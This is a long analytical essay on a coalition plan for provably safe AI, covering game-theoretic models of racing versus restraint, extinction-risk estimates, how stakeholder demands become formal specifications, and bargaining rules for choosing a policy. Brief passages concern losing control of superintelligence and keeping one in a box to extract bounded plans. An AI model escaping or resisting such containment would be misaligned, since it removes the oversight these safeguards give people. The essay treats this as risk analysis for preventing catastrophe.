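Most published estimates of the danger are well below 34%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. It also reports estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, and up to 20% from Musk. Amodei saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Sundar Pichai of Google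 called the underlying risk "pretty high" in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) but did not give a number.

In the annex to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple said he believed that many decision-makers already saw the risk as nontrivial. That looks right for the heads of AI companies, but in the game he published a year later, a nontrivial risk isn't enough to make joining better than racing. On his other assumptions, an executive who put the risk at 20% would still do best by racing. None of the estimates above comes from a head of government, and the coalition needs governments at least as much as it needs executives.

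The comparison is a little unfair to Dalrymple, because his 50% is the risk if mainstream AI wins. The published estimates are mostly of the overall risk, which allows for the chance that people avert the danger. Pichai made this explicit when he argued that humanity would be more likely to rally as the risk rose. Someone who thought a race had a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, but that people had an even chance of preventing the race, could reasonably put the overall risk at 20%. That person would be above Dalrymple's threshold.

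Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, came closer to answering the question in the model. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and then most people could die. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that he also saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. "Expect" suggests that he puts the probability of losing control above one half, although losing control is not quite the same as losing everything.

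How much a player cares about the future can matter as much as its view of the risk. The cost of restraint comes early and most of the benefit comes late, so patient players will accept restraint at a much lower level of danger. The thresholds below keep the ten years and 16.9%:

| Discount rate | Accident risk needed for mutual restraint to be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5.33% | 34% |
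| 10% | 52% |

Dalrymple used the 1% rate himself when he tested how the game changes with accident risk. At that rate, even Hubinger's figure of just over 10% would be enough to make the game a stag hunt. Assurance would still be difficult, because a player that put the risk at 20% would need to be about 75% confident that the other would join.

At a discount rate of 10%, the game is no longer a stag hunt, even with Dalrymple's 50% accident risk. Investors in young technology companies usually want returns well above 10%, so a company that served only its investors might see a prisoner's dilemma where its government saw a stag hunt. However, the formula holds unconstrained AI's earnings constant from year to year, and they would probably grow. If they grew by 4% a year, a discount rate of 5.33% would have about the same effect as a rate of 1.3% without growth, making waiting look much more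 attractive.

Because the incentive to join depends on accident risk, safety research could make joining less attractive. Suppose researchers cut the risk of mainstream AI from 50% to 30%. A race would then be worth 0.39 to each player instead of 0.28. But racing alone would now be worth 0.70, more than the 0.66 from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint would no longer be an equilibrium. The research could still be worth doing, especially if the coalition was unlikely to form.

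### Unequal players and partial cheating

Dalrymple treats the players as identical, but the United States and China have very different amounts of computing power, as do the leading companies and their smaller rivals. Suppose one player would win an ordinary race 80% of the time, with the other payoffs unchanged. If both raced, the outcome would be worth 0.41 to the leader and 0.14 to the follower. The leader would need about 69% confidence to join, and the follower only about 29%. This fits the common observation that those who are behind support a pause more readily. The coalition would therefore need to reassure its most powerful members the most.

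Real members also have more than two choices. A company could join but keep a small unrestricted project going as insurance, or slow down by half and claim full compliance. Other members might respond by starting similar projects, and the coalition could gradually turn back into a race without anyone openly leaving it.

The model assumes that nobody can detect cheating or respond to it. Even imperfect detection could change the result if the other members discovered the cheating early enough that the cheater faced an ordinary race instead of keeping its advantage. If the accident risk is 25%, Amodei's figure, a member would no longer gain by cheating once the others caught it about 27% of the time. If the risk is 10%, they would have to catch it about 59% of the time.

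A player could also use the safe methods selfishly, by writing a specification entirely for its own benefit. Dalrymple excludes this option by defining a safe design as multilateral. But he warns in the thesis that the programme's machine-learning work could substantially help people misuse AI while making accidents less likely, so he wanted that work kept in a secure institution.

### What losing costs, and what the coalition shares

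In the model, a player that loses to a mainstream rival gets only 10% of what it could have had by winning. Even if mainstream AI were perfectly safe, a race would be worth 0.55 to each player, less than the 0.66 from mutual restraint. The players would be in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing while the other held back would be worth 0.98, but both would prefer an enforceable agreement to a race. So part of the case for the coalition is the fear of living under whoever wins, which would remain even if there were no risk of AI escaping human control.

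The same fear makes it harder to join first. If the loser of a race kept half of the winner's value instead of a tenth, misplaced trust would do a player less harm, and the confidence needed to join would fall from 57% to about 41%. Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* suggests that advanced AI could bring this about by helping states design and deploy unprecedented defensive systems, which would make mutual cooperation feasible. Drexler thinks most people overlook this possibility and regard mutual competition as the only realistic outcome because no state willingly accepts subordination. In Dalrymple's terms, a country with good defences could risk trusting a rival that it still considered fairly likely to cheat.

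The most convenient assumption for the coalition is probably that the less favoured member gets 99% as much value as the other. Dalrymple bases this on his definition of a safe design, and the members would have to negotiate shares that made it true. If neither member knew beforehand which of them would do worse, mutual restraint would stop being an equilibrium once the less favoured member's value fell below about half of the other's. A member that expected to be the less favoured one would need about 76% of the other's value to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

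The winner also loses nothing by sharing in this model. The winner of a safe race gets 0.66 and the loser gets almost as much, so together they have about 1.3. Under aligned mainstream AI they would have only 1.10 between them, even though they would have sacrificed nothing. Dalrymple could defend this assumption if AI produced so much wealth that each country could have nearly everything it wanted, or if the loser of a race would suffer far more than the winner gained. The assumption is much less plausible for military supremacy, which two rivals cannot both have. If the members instead had to divide 66% of the 1.10 equally, each would expect about 0.36 from mutual restraint and 0.49 from racing alone. They would again face a prisoner's dilemma, with the same technology and the same 50% chance that racing would end in catastrophe.

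## Who is represented and how their demands become specifications

In Dalrymple's game, the less favoured member of a safe coalition gets 99% as much as the other. Whether a real coalition would come close to this depends on what its members write into the system's specifications. They first have to express what they want in mathematics, and Dalrymple's 2022 post proposes tools for doing so.

### From a wish to a formal limit

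Suppose a woman living near a disputed border has only one demand, that the system not get her family killed. Somebody first has to put this demand on the agenda. Kolly and Segerie describe an agenda-setting system that recommends which moral demand people should formalise next. Dalrymple also wanted it to help the parties' representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. These roles would give it a lot of influence, because a proof covers only the demands that somebody has formalised. If the woman's demand is still near the bottom of the list at deployment, the proof won't cover it, even if no one ever voted against it.

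Next, an AI elicitor interviews her and drafts a specification. A natural first draft limits how much the system may add to anyone's risk of violent death. For every person v,

P( v dies violently, AI running ) − P( v dies violently, AI does nothing ) ≤ 10⁻⁴

A limit of one in ten thousand on each person's added risk of death would allow about 800,000 extra deaths among eight billion people. The example in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis is far stricter because it limits the chance that even one person is harmed who would otherwise have been fine.

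The two versions also treat rescues differently. Suppose the system removed a 2% risk that bandits would shoot the woman and added a 1% risk that its own guards would. The first draft would permit this because her total risk of being shot would fall, but the 2024 version would not. Some people would accept the trade, and others would consider it exactly what they wanted to forbid. The elicitor would have to explain the difference in plain words, because few people would spot it in the symbols.

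Other elicitors then look for loopholes. A permanent curfew would reduce violent deaths, so she asks for a limit on confinement. A famine would also satisfy the draft, since starvation isn't violence, so she asks for another limit. Each added limit also rules out some policies people might have liked.

This search can reveal a gap but can't show that none remains. Dalrymple's proofs are meant to remove that weakness from testing policies, but testing specifications still has it. Ammann observes in the 2026 thesis that as verification improves, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. She therefore wants tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and awkward cases.

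People still have to read the resulting specifications. Dalrymple anticipated the objection that humans judge formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. He hoped that well-chosen concepts would keep specifications short, and he pointed to Google's code, where by his account at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines. He also warned that reading an AI's summary cannot replace understanding the formal text. The Google comparison is only partly reassuring, because programmers find many of the mistakes that remain after review when the software fails in use. If a limit on violent death contained a mistake, people might die before anyone found it.

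### Keeping track of consent

A version-control system for preferences would store each draft. Dalrymple modelled it on the version-control system for the world model, which records deference as well as approval and disagreement. Deference works better for facts than for values. A small country without virologists might sensibly defer to another country's model of a pandemic, but if it also deferred on how much risk its people should bear, it would give up its say in that decision.

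Disagreements about limits need different treatment from disagreements about science. The world model can include two rival forecasts, but if one government accepts a risk of one in ten thousand and its neighbour insists on one in a million, a single policy has to satisfy both or exceed one government's limit. Kolly and Segerie expect most demands to conflict in similar ways, which is why the plan needs a bargaining solver.

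Specifications also go out of date when the science changes. For example, the first draft might define a violent death as one caused by physical force. If the modellers later add networked insulin pumps to the world model, a hacker could kill somebody without using force, so the parties would have to revise the definition. Dalrymple calls this kind of update "rebasing", a term from programming.

It's unclear whether the woman's approval should carry over when the world model is revised. If it carries over automatically, the people who edit the model can change what she agreed to without asking her, but if it lapses, every scientific revision reopens the negotiation. A workable rule might be to keep her approval only when the new text gives the same answer as the old one in every case she considered. This problem would arise often, because ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals*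 (2024) envisages specifications that stakeholders can continually adjust.

### Whose demands count

None of these tools determines which people get an elicitor. Kolly and Segerie list four unsolved problems: who the stakeholders are, how they are represented, how much weight each gets, and how to measure each one's gains and losses. In the annex, Dalrymple conceded that the plan requires "saying something substantive about who gets to be high-bargaining-power stakeholders". He mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives only as examples.

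Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone whom a system affects as a stakeholder. For a policy that acts on the whole world, this means everyone alive, so most of the difficulty moves to representation and weighting. The rules that governments would most likely propose give very different results:

| Weighting rule | United States | China | Everyone else |
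|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| Contribution, measured by compute | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Giving each state one vote, as the UN General Assembly does, would let governments representing less than 5% of the world's people form a majority. Weighting votes by population would treat individuals equally, but it would give the United States only 4% of the vote in a project that relied on it for most of the computing power. Congress seems unlikely to agree to that.

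Weighting by contribution gives powerful members a reason to join, but the woman's demand would count for almost nothing if her country had no data centres. It may also reward the same strength twice, since a member that could manage alone can already get good terms by threatening to leave. The coalition could combine the rules, using contribution to divide control over construction and using population to decide whose interests the solver weighs. The United States might reasonably reply that the solver's weighting matters more than control over construction.

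Each group also needs someone to speak for it. Elected representatives answer to voters, but only their own. China doesn't hold competitive national elections, so a coalition that insisted on elected representatives could exclude the country it most needs to restrain.

Citizens' assemblies avoid this by choosing ordinary people at random, but a global one would have few or no members from many countries. An assembly of 1,000 would include about 180 Indians and 40 Americans, and a country of eight million people would have more than a one-in-three chance of having no member at all. Organisers could reserve seats for small countries, but they would then have to choose weights again. An authoritarian government could also pressure its citizens who took part.

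Future people need proxies, and many of them will be born within decades. About 130 million babies are born each year, so a policy that ran for thirty years would govern nearly four billion people born too late to object to its adoption. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies but has no vote in their decisions. Giving such a proxy bargaining weight would be harder to justify, because the people it represents can never correct it.

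Bachmann and colleagues suggest that organisations with technical expertise could represent the wider public, and that the weights might differ from one decision to another. They want people to settle the weights democratically too, perhaps through a deliberative council advised by experts. Someone would still have to decide who sits on the council, but that may be easier than choosing the weights directly, since people can agree on a fair lottery before they know whom it will favour.

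The measurement problem remains even when everyone accepts the weights. Suppose one country has 1 killing per 100,000 people a year, another has 30, and a policy halves both rates. The second country saves thirty times as many lives per head, but the proportional reduction is the same in both.

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, propose recording each person's judgments as a row in a large table. They score a possible future k for person i by adding up, over every item j in the table,

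score = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ mⱼₖ

where w is how well the item matches the person's wishes and m is how well the future matches the item. Say the woman gives safety from violence 0.9 and freedom of movement 0.6. If a permanent curfew scores 1 on safety and −1 on movement, its total is 0.3. If the present scores 0 on safety and 1 on movement, its total is 0.6, so she prefers the present. But the sum also implies that a big enough gain in safety would compensate her for any loss of freedom, and she may not see her demands that way. Konya and colleagues leave open how to combine different people's rows into one decision.

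### Asking people to agree on less

Dalrymple hoped to make agreement easier by asking for modest specifications. If his Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is right, the parties can leave most moral questions open. Two people who disagree about euthanasia can still agree that nobody should murder them. *Safety First*, an online explanation of the hypothesis, describes it as the hope that safety can be separated from the larger goal of making AI do good.

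Many of the conditions would protect boundaries, which Dalrymple represents with Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a statistical concept for the layer through which a system and its surroundings affect each other, as a person's skin roughly does. In the annex to Kolly and Segerie, he explained that the architecture could protect people from violence and pandemics, which cross the boundary from outside, but probably not from cancer, which develops within it. The advantage of this limit is that the architecture never gets permission to interfere with people's bodies for their own good, which many stakeholders would fear.

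People also disagree about boundaries. The woman's government and its neighbour both claim the same valley, so a system that respects national boundaries has to use somebody's map. A ban on crossing the present line would favour whichever army already holds the valley. To detect effects like this, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report who defines a safety limit and whether it suppresses some populations more than others.

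Dalrymple also wanted to guarantee a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to maintain at least their previous standard of living. This would reassure people who feared that AI would make them poor. Taken literally, though, the guarantee would protect a billionaire's fortune as much as a farmer's food supply, so stakeholders who consider the present distribution unjust would have reason to object.

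*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a reply to the passage about cancer, goes further. It doubts that any finite list of rules could ensure humanity's survival and warns that an AI following only such rules could lead to a dystopia. The objection is stronger the longer the system runs. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, but they considered it risky to rely on a partial solution for decades. A coalition that chose the shorter period would have to renew its agreement every few weeks.

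### The task reopens the dispute

Even a perfect list of prohibitions would not specify what the system should do. The coalition wants it to end the acute risk period, so some of the specifications have to describe how. Two governments could accept every prohibition and still disagree about this. One might want the system to find and disable unlicensed AI data centres. The other might have several of these and prefer a system that only strengthens defences, for example by securing software and speeding up vaccine production. Their dispute would be about power and sovereignty, and agreeing to prohibit murder would not resolve it.

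The prohibitions may eventually require the system to intervene against others. In a footnote to the 2022 post, Dalrymple specifies that for an initial period, while the system builds planetary-scale infrastructure, only the effects of its own actions would count against it. This implies that it would later have to keep violations close to zero whoever caused them. At first the system must not kill the woman's family, but later it would also have to stop the neighbouring army from killing them. She might welcome the change, but a government that had agreed to the first system could easily refuse the second.

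A possible reply is to authorise less at a time. *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* describes a version of Dalrymple's approach in which people keep a superintelligent system in a box and extract only plans that cover bounded tasks over finite periods and provably respect human boundaries. Governments would find it much easier to approve a plan to secure hospital computers than a plan to secure the world. But ending the acute risk period is a large task, and a government asked to approve the first of many steps would want to know what the last one would lead to.

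### What ARIA asked for and funded

ARIA assigned these questions to TA1.4, the sociotechnical integration strand of its programme. Dalrymple's call for proposals, published in October 2024, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months, with another £1 million reserved for later work on the technology's effects on society. The two sums together are about 7% of the programme's £59 million. Dalrymple asked for ways to help people deliberate about specifications, and for bargaining methods for irreconcilable differences. The call also covered public oversight, the internal governance of AI developers, and how to share the benefits fairly.

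One of the more concrete requests was for societal risk curves, which show how often a society will tolerate accidents of different sizes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Extending this to AI requires deciding how quickly tolerance should fall as the death toll rises. If it falls in proportion, an accident that kills a million people is tolerable at most once in 100 million years. If it falls with the square of the death toll, the limit is once in two trillion years. Two stakeholders who accept the same limit for industrial accidents could therefore easily differ by a factor of 20,000 on the limit for an AI accident of this size.

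Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that nobody has agreed on such thresholds for AI, and that industry laboratories and safety-focused organisations have been setting them without democratic deliberation. The criticism also applies to Dalrymple's figure of one in ten thousand if anyone treats it as more than an illustration.

ARIA funded six teams, and two are closest to the problem of representation. Markus Brill's team at the University of Warwick works on aggregating people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya's team at the AI & Democracy Foundation works on deliberative specifications. The foundation says it designs deliberative processes that define formal safety specifications and researches how to make AI companies democratically accountable. The other four projects concern AI that follows the law, better formal models of society,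 governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify safety without revealing private data.

Ammann kept this part of the thesis when she rewrote it in 2026. She would count it a success if the specifications came "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This standard is demanding, and it would be hard to check because most people will never reflect on a formal specification.

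### A veto for minorities

Brill's project has produced a detailed proposal for deciding what a society should accept. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) suppose that each person ranks a set of options and marks the acceptable ones. They give three reasons to reject an option: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists. Several options can pass, and someone chooses between them later.

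The rule they favour for combining the first two reasons gives minorities a veto that grows with their size. A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and

(size of the group) / (number of people who accept the option) > 1 − (share of options that the whole group prefers to it)

Suppose 100 voters are choosing among ten possible limits on violent death, and the 20 who live near the border all rank the limits in the same order. If the other 80 accept a lax limit, the left side is 0.25, so the 20 can block that limit if they prefer at least eight of the ten options to it. They can therefore block their two worst options, whereas simple majority rule would let them block neither. Any group that makes up more than half of the voters can block whatever it finds unacceptable.

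Because this veto depends on a share of the options, whoever writes the list can weaken it. If someone adds ten even laxer limits, the border voters prefer at most nine of the 20 options to either of the two they originally blocked. They would need to prefer at least 16 to block it, so both would survive. A minority offered this rule should therefore ask who controls the agenda-setting system.

Dong and colleagues tested several rules on five datasets. In one, annotators ranked four AI answers to each of 319 ethical prompts and could flag answers as unacceptable. Another contained 60 simulated choices based on 301 people's priorities for allocating donated kidneys. In 50 of the 319 prompts and 37 of the 60 kidney cases, majority rule passed at least one option that a minority should have been able to block, given its size. A purely proportional veto instead passed options that fewer than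 half of the people accepted, which happened in 52 of the prompts and all the kidney cases.

The favoured rule made neither mistake in any dataset. Its mathematics guarantees this, so the simpler rules' failure rates are more informative. The test doesn't show how the rule would work in a negotiation, because Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully. Voters can help block only the options they call unacceptable, so a government would have a reason to call nearly every option unacceptable.

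### Deliberation with an AI mediator

Deliberation, unlike a voting rule, gives people a chance to change their minds. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, with 5,734 participants in Britain and published the results in 2024. In small groups, each participant wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted statements the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the AI revised it.

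Participants preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' statements 56% of the time, and their views often converged. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public gave similar results. This is modest but useful evidence that AI could help strangers find wording they can all accept, which is much of an elicitor's job when several people share a demand.

An earlier experiment came closer to writing a specification. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. But the rules were in ordinary English, and nobody had to prove that the model would obey them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2024) cites the project as an example of how democratic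 processes could improve public involvement in decisions about AI.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about how states bargain. The participants spoke for themselves and could change their minds freely, whereas diplomats have instructions and may have to conceal what their government would accept. The participants also came from one country at a time and had little to lose if the group chose a statement they disliked. A government that disliked the coalition's specifications could leave and build its own AI.

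## How the bargaining solver chooses a policy

The coalition would need a single policy even if every party stated its demands perfectly. In Dalrymple's 2022 post, the bargaining solver calculates how much utility each stakeholder would get from each candidate policy and selects a Pareto-optimal compromise. A compromise is Pareto-optimal if no available change would help one party without hurting another. An unfair policy that gives one country nearly everything can meet this condition, so the solver also needs a rule for dividing the gains. The 2022 post doesn't name one, but Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) proposes Nash bargaining, with gains measured from what a "random dictator" would choose.

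### From many candidates to one choice

Each weighting of the specifications produces its own candidate policy. If the weights move in steps of one tenth, there are 11 possible weightings for two specifications and 92,378 for ten. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats retraining for every weighting as unacceptably inefficient. Its method trains one network that outputs the parameters of a suitable policy for any weighting. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) looks for gaps in the range of trade-offs found so far and fine-tunes the policies around them. Methods like these could greatly reduce the computation needed for the search, but the coalition would still need a proof certificate for any policy it deployed.

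The solver then uses the world model to predict what each policy would do, and scores the results against each stakeholder's specifications. For an invented example, take the dispute over whether to disable unlicensed AI data centres or only strengthen defences. The first government wants the centres disabled, and the second owns several. Policy A disables all of them, policy B disables only the largest, and policy C only strengthens defences. Each government measures its gain over the status quo on its own scale:

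| Policy | First government | Second government |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 7 |

Next, the solver discards dominated policies. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well for everyone and better for someone, so the solver would discard a policy worth (6, 4), which B dominates. A policy worth (6, 5.2) is harder to judge because none of the three policies dominates it, but a lottery that picks B three times in four and C otherwise has an expected value of (6, 5.5), which is equal for the first government and better for the second.

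When the best compromise is a lottery, neither government would trust the other to draw the winner. Dalrymple suggested a verifiable source of randomness such as drand, a public service in which several independent organisations jointly publish random numbers at regular intervals. The governments could agree on Monday to use the number that drand publishes at noon on Friday. B wins if the number is divisible by three, and A wins otherwise. Neither government could predict or change the number by itself, and anyone could check the result.

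Lotteries can make agreement possible where no single policy would. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) gives an example with three stakeholders and three options. Each option falls below at least one stakeholder's minimum, but a lottery with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15% satisfies all three stakeholders on average. Stakeholders actually receive that average when a company splits its traffic between models in those proportions. But if the coalition draws only once, at least one stakeholder will get an option it would have rejected, and it may refuse to honour the result. Deploying policies for a week at a time would help, because the governments could then run A for two weeks in every three instead of holding a single lottery that could commit them to it for thirty years.

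### Three rules for dividing the gains

John Nash proposed his rule in *The Bargaining Problem* in 1950. It multiplies the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they strike no bargain, and picks the outcome with the largest product:

maximise (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Here u is a party's utility from the outcome and d is its utility without a bargain. If the disagreement point is the status quo, the products for A, B and C are 20, 35 and 21, and no lottery among the three gives a higher product than B, so the rule picks B.

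Nash derived the rule from four axioms. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal. Parties in identical positions must get the same utility. The outcome must not change if a party's utility is measured in different units or from a different zero point, or if an option that the rule didn't choose is removed. Only the Nash rule satisfies all four, under certain conditions on the set of possible outcomes. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that theorists usually assume the set is closed and convex, so that exactly one solution exists. A set is convex if it contains every average of its members, and allowing lotteries over outcomes makes the set convex.

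The axiom about removed options could save the coalition a lot of work. If the rule picks B, engineers need a proof certificate only for B, because the rule would still pick B if A and C turned out to be impossible to verify.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to this axiom in 1975. To see why, suppose that engineers improve policy A so that the second government gains 4 from it instead of 2. The Nash rule then moves almost entirely to A, and the second government's expected gain falls from 5 to about 4.1. It would have good reason to oppose research that improved its own options. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the axiom with one that prevents this, and showed that the new set of axioms leads to a different rule. Each party gets the same fraction of the most it could hope for:

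(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂)

where m is the most a party could get without leaving the other worse off than if there were no bargain. In the original example m is 10 for the first government and 7 for the second. The rule picks B with a probability of 98% and A otherwise, which is worth about (7.1, 4.9). After the improvement to A, the second government's expected gain rises to 5.1.

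But under this rule, an option can affect the outcome even when nobody would choose it. If C were removed from the original list, the second government would expect 4 instead of 4.9. Each government would therefore try to get its favorite policy onto the list. The coalition would have to verify these policies too, or a government could improve its share by listing an unrealistic one.

The third candidate is a weighted sum:

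maximise w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for maximizing a weighted sum of utilities in 1955. He assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, follows the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that the group must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and a small change in them can greatly change the outcome. If the first government's weight is between one third and one half, B has the highest sum. At 51%, A does, and the second government's gain drops from 5 to 2. The ranking also doesn't depend on the disagreement point, so the top option can leave a member worse off than walking away would.

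Better algorithms won't settle which rule to use, because choosing between a product of gains and equal fractions is "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser" (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). Public opinion could offer some guidance. In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), people who judged randomly generated compromises preferred those from the Nash product to those from a simple sum. This gives the Nash rule some claim to legitimacy, although the participants weren't risking their own country's security.

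### What counts as having no bargain

The disagreement point can matter as much as the rule. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* observes that designers have to specify it but usually leave it implicit. If the first government could expect a utility of 6 from racing, it would now reject C, which gives it only 3. The Nash products of A and B would become 4 × 2 = 8 and 1 × 5 = 5. A lottery that picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3 would have expected utilities of (9, 3) and a higher Nash product of 3 × 3 = 9.

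The table compares the rules in both situations. It includes the egalitarian rule, which maximises the smallest gain.

| Rule | Disagreement point (0, 0) | Disagreement point (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (7, 5) | (9, 3) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (7.1, 4.9) | (8.5, 3.5) |
| Egalitarian | (5.7, 5.7) | (9, 3) |
| Weighted sum, 40% weight on the first | (7, 5) | (7, 5) |

Under every rule except the weighted sum, the first government gets a larger share because it could race, even though it never does. The effect is large. Negotiators can weight the Nash rule by raising each government's gain to a power, and with a disagreement point of (0, 0), they would have to give the first government three times the second's weight to reach (9, 3). A coalition that agreed to weight countries by population could therefore lose much of the benefit through its choice of disagreement point.

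Dalrymple's texts use different baselines for different purposes. His 2022 test for joining compares the plan with the default, which includes the race. His 2023 list describes the status quo as a world in which no powerful AI system takes any action. In a comment under the list, he defined a Pareto improvement relative to "no superintelligence". This baseline is much better for countries without an AI industry, because it excludes the leaders' chance of winning the race. Its weakness is that nobody can bring about a world without superintelligence by refusing to sign.

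Using the expected race as the disagreement point would be more realistic. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) does something similar for a neural network with several competing objectives, treating them as players in a game and using an approximate equilibrium of their competition as the disagreement point. Computing the equilibrium of an AI race would be far harder, because the solver would need information about the governments' secret capabilities and an agreed estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Using the expected race would also reward complacency, because a government that thinks racing is safe has a better outside option than one that fears it.

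Economists have found that an outside option doesn't always have this much influence. In 1989 Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton published an experiment in which pairs of people divided a sum of money and one of them could leave for a fixed payment. In most cases, the payment affected the division only if it was more than that person would have received without the option to leave. A threat to leave for less isn't credible. By this reasoning, the governments should still choose B when racing is worth 6 to the first government, because B gives it 7. If racing were worth 8 to it, they would have to move to (8, 4), just enough to keep it from leaving. Treating 8 as the disagreement point would instead lead to policy A, with payoffs of (10, 2).

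Whether racing is an outside option or part of the disagreement point depends on what AI companies do during the negotiations. If they pause, racing is an outside option, and it should affect the agreement only if a government would really leave the talks to race. If they keep racing, both sides live with the race until they agree, so it belongs in the disagreement point. Besides reducing danger, a temporary pause during negotiations would therefore strengthen the weaker parties, which gives the leaders a reason to resist it.

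Patience matters for the same reason. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes a model in which two parties take turns making offers and both lose something from delay. As they become more patient, the division approaches the Nash solution. The more patient party gets more. When the delay between offers is short, a party that discounts the future at 5% a year gets two thirds of a divisible prize when bargaining with one that discounts it at 10%. A government facing an election would be at a disadvantage against one that wasn't.

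### The random dictator

Dalrymple's 2023 proposal tries to make the baseline fair by using a random dictator policy, which picks one stakeholder by lot and lets that stakeholder choose. In the example, the first government would choose A and the second would choose C, so a lottery with equal chances is worth an average of 6.5 to the first and 4.5 to the second. From that baseline, the Nash rule picks B, which is better than the lottery for both governments. The calculation does not depend on their ability to race.

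One commenter objected that this baseline would give fanatics enormous power. Suppose a few people believe heretics deserve endless torture and consider everyone else a heretic. If one of them might become dictator of a superintelligent system, everyone else would concede almost anything to avoid it. Dalrymple replied that the dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. Torturing heretics would make them worse off than in that world, so the dictator could not choose it.

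The commenter answered that the list might then be empty. Two fanatics with different definitions of "heretic" could together condemn everybody. If neither could tolerate any benefit to a heretic, nothing could improve anyone's life without making one of the fanatics worse off by his own standards. This is a serious problem for a plan that aims at Pareto improvements "for all citizens", because among eight billion people there are probably at least two such fanatics. It matters less if the parties are governments, although governments competing over rank would have the same effect.

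One remedy is to disregard certain preferences about other people. Harsanyi wanted to exclude malice and other antisocial preferences from the sum. The commenter proposed giving each person a say over which preferences about that person the system adopts. Either version would deal with the fanatics, but somebody would have to decide which preferences count as malicious. For example, a government that wants its rival's missiles destroyed also has a preference about other people, but it would describe that preference as self-defence.

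### Threats

A party can also improve its share by making disagreement worse for the other side. Suppose the second government can sabotage the first one's data centres, with some harm to itself, which would change the disagreement point from (6, 0) to (2, −1). The Nash rule then picks A with probability 1/6 and B with probability 5/6, for an expected value of (7.5, 4.5), so the second government gains 1.5 without sabotaging anything.

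In Nash's 1953 model of bargaining with threats, each party first commits itself to a threat, knowing how it will affect the bargain. Nobody has to carry out a threat, because fully informed, rational parties always agree. But governments are not fully informed about each other. One might refuse to concede because it doubts the other can carry out the sabotage, and the other might then do it to protect its credibility. Preparing the sabotage would be expensive and dangerous even if the bargain succeeded.

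In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes a possible remedy. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain in a way that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. For instance, even if the two governments disagreed about what was fair, they might agree that a failed negotiation would lead only to a token attack on one empty building. They would still bargain as though failure would lead to a real attack, so their shares would stay at (7.5, 4.5), but a breakdown would do little damage.

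The remedy limits the harm from threats, but a government that built weapons to get a better bargain would still get one. DiGiovanni also warns that the parties might not adopt such improvements, because people or AI systems could first lock in commitments that conflict with them. Using the no-superintelligence baseline could keep threats from affecting the solver's choice of policy. But the second government could still threaten the first directly, and the first might then accept less than it would get under that policy.

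### Exaggerated demands

The Nash rule gives stakeholders a reason to misrepresent their goals, although Dalrymple hoped that a fair process would let them work together "without hiding their goals". Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the second government reports gains of (0, 3.5, 7) from A, B and C instead of its true gains of (2, 5, 7). The rule then picks C with a probability of 37.5% and B otherwise. The second government's true expected gain rises from 5 to 5.75, while the first government's falls from 7 to 5.5.

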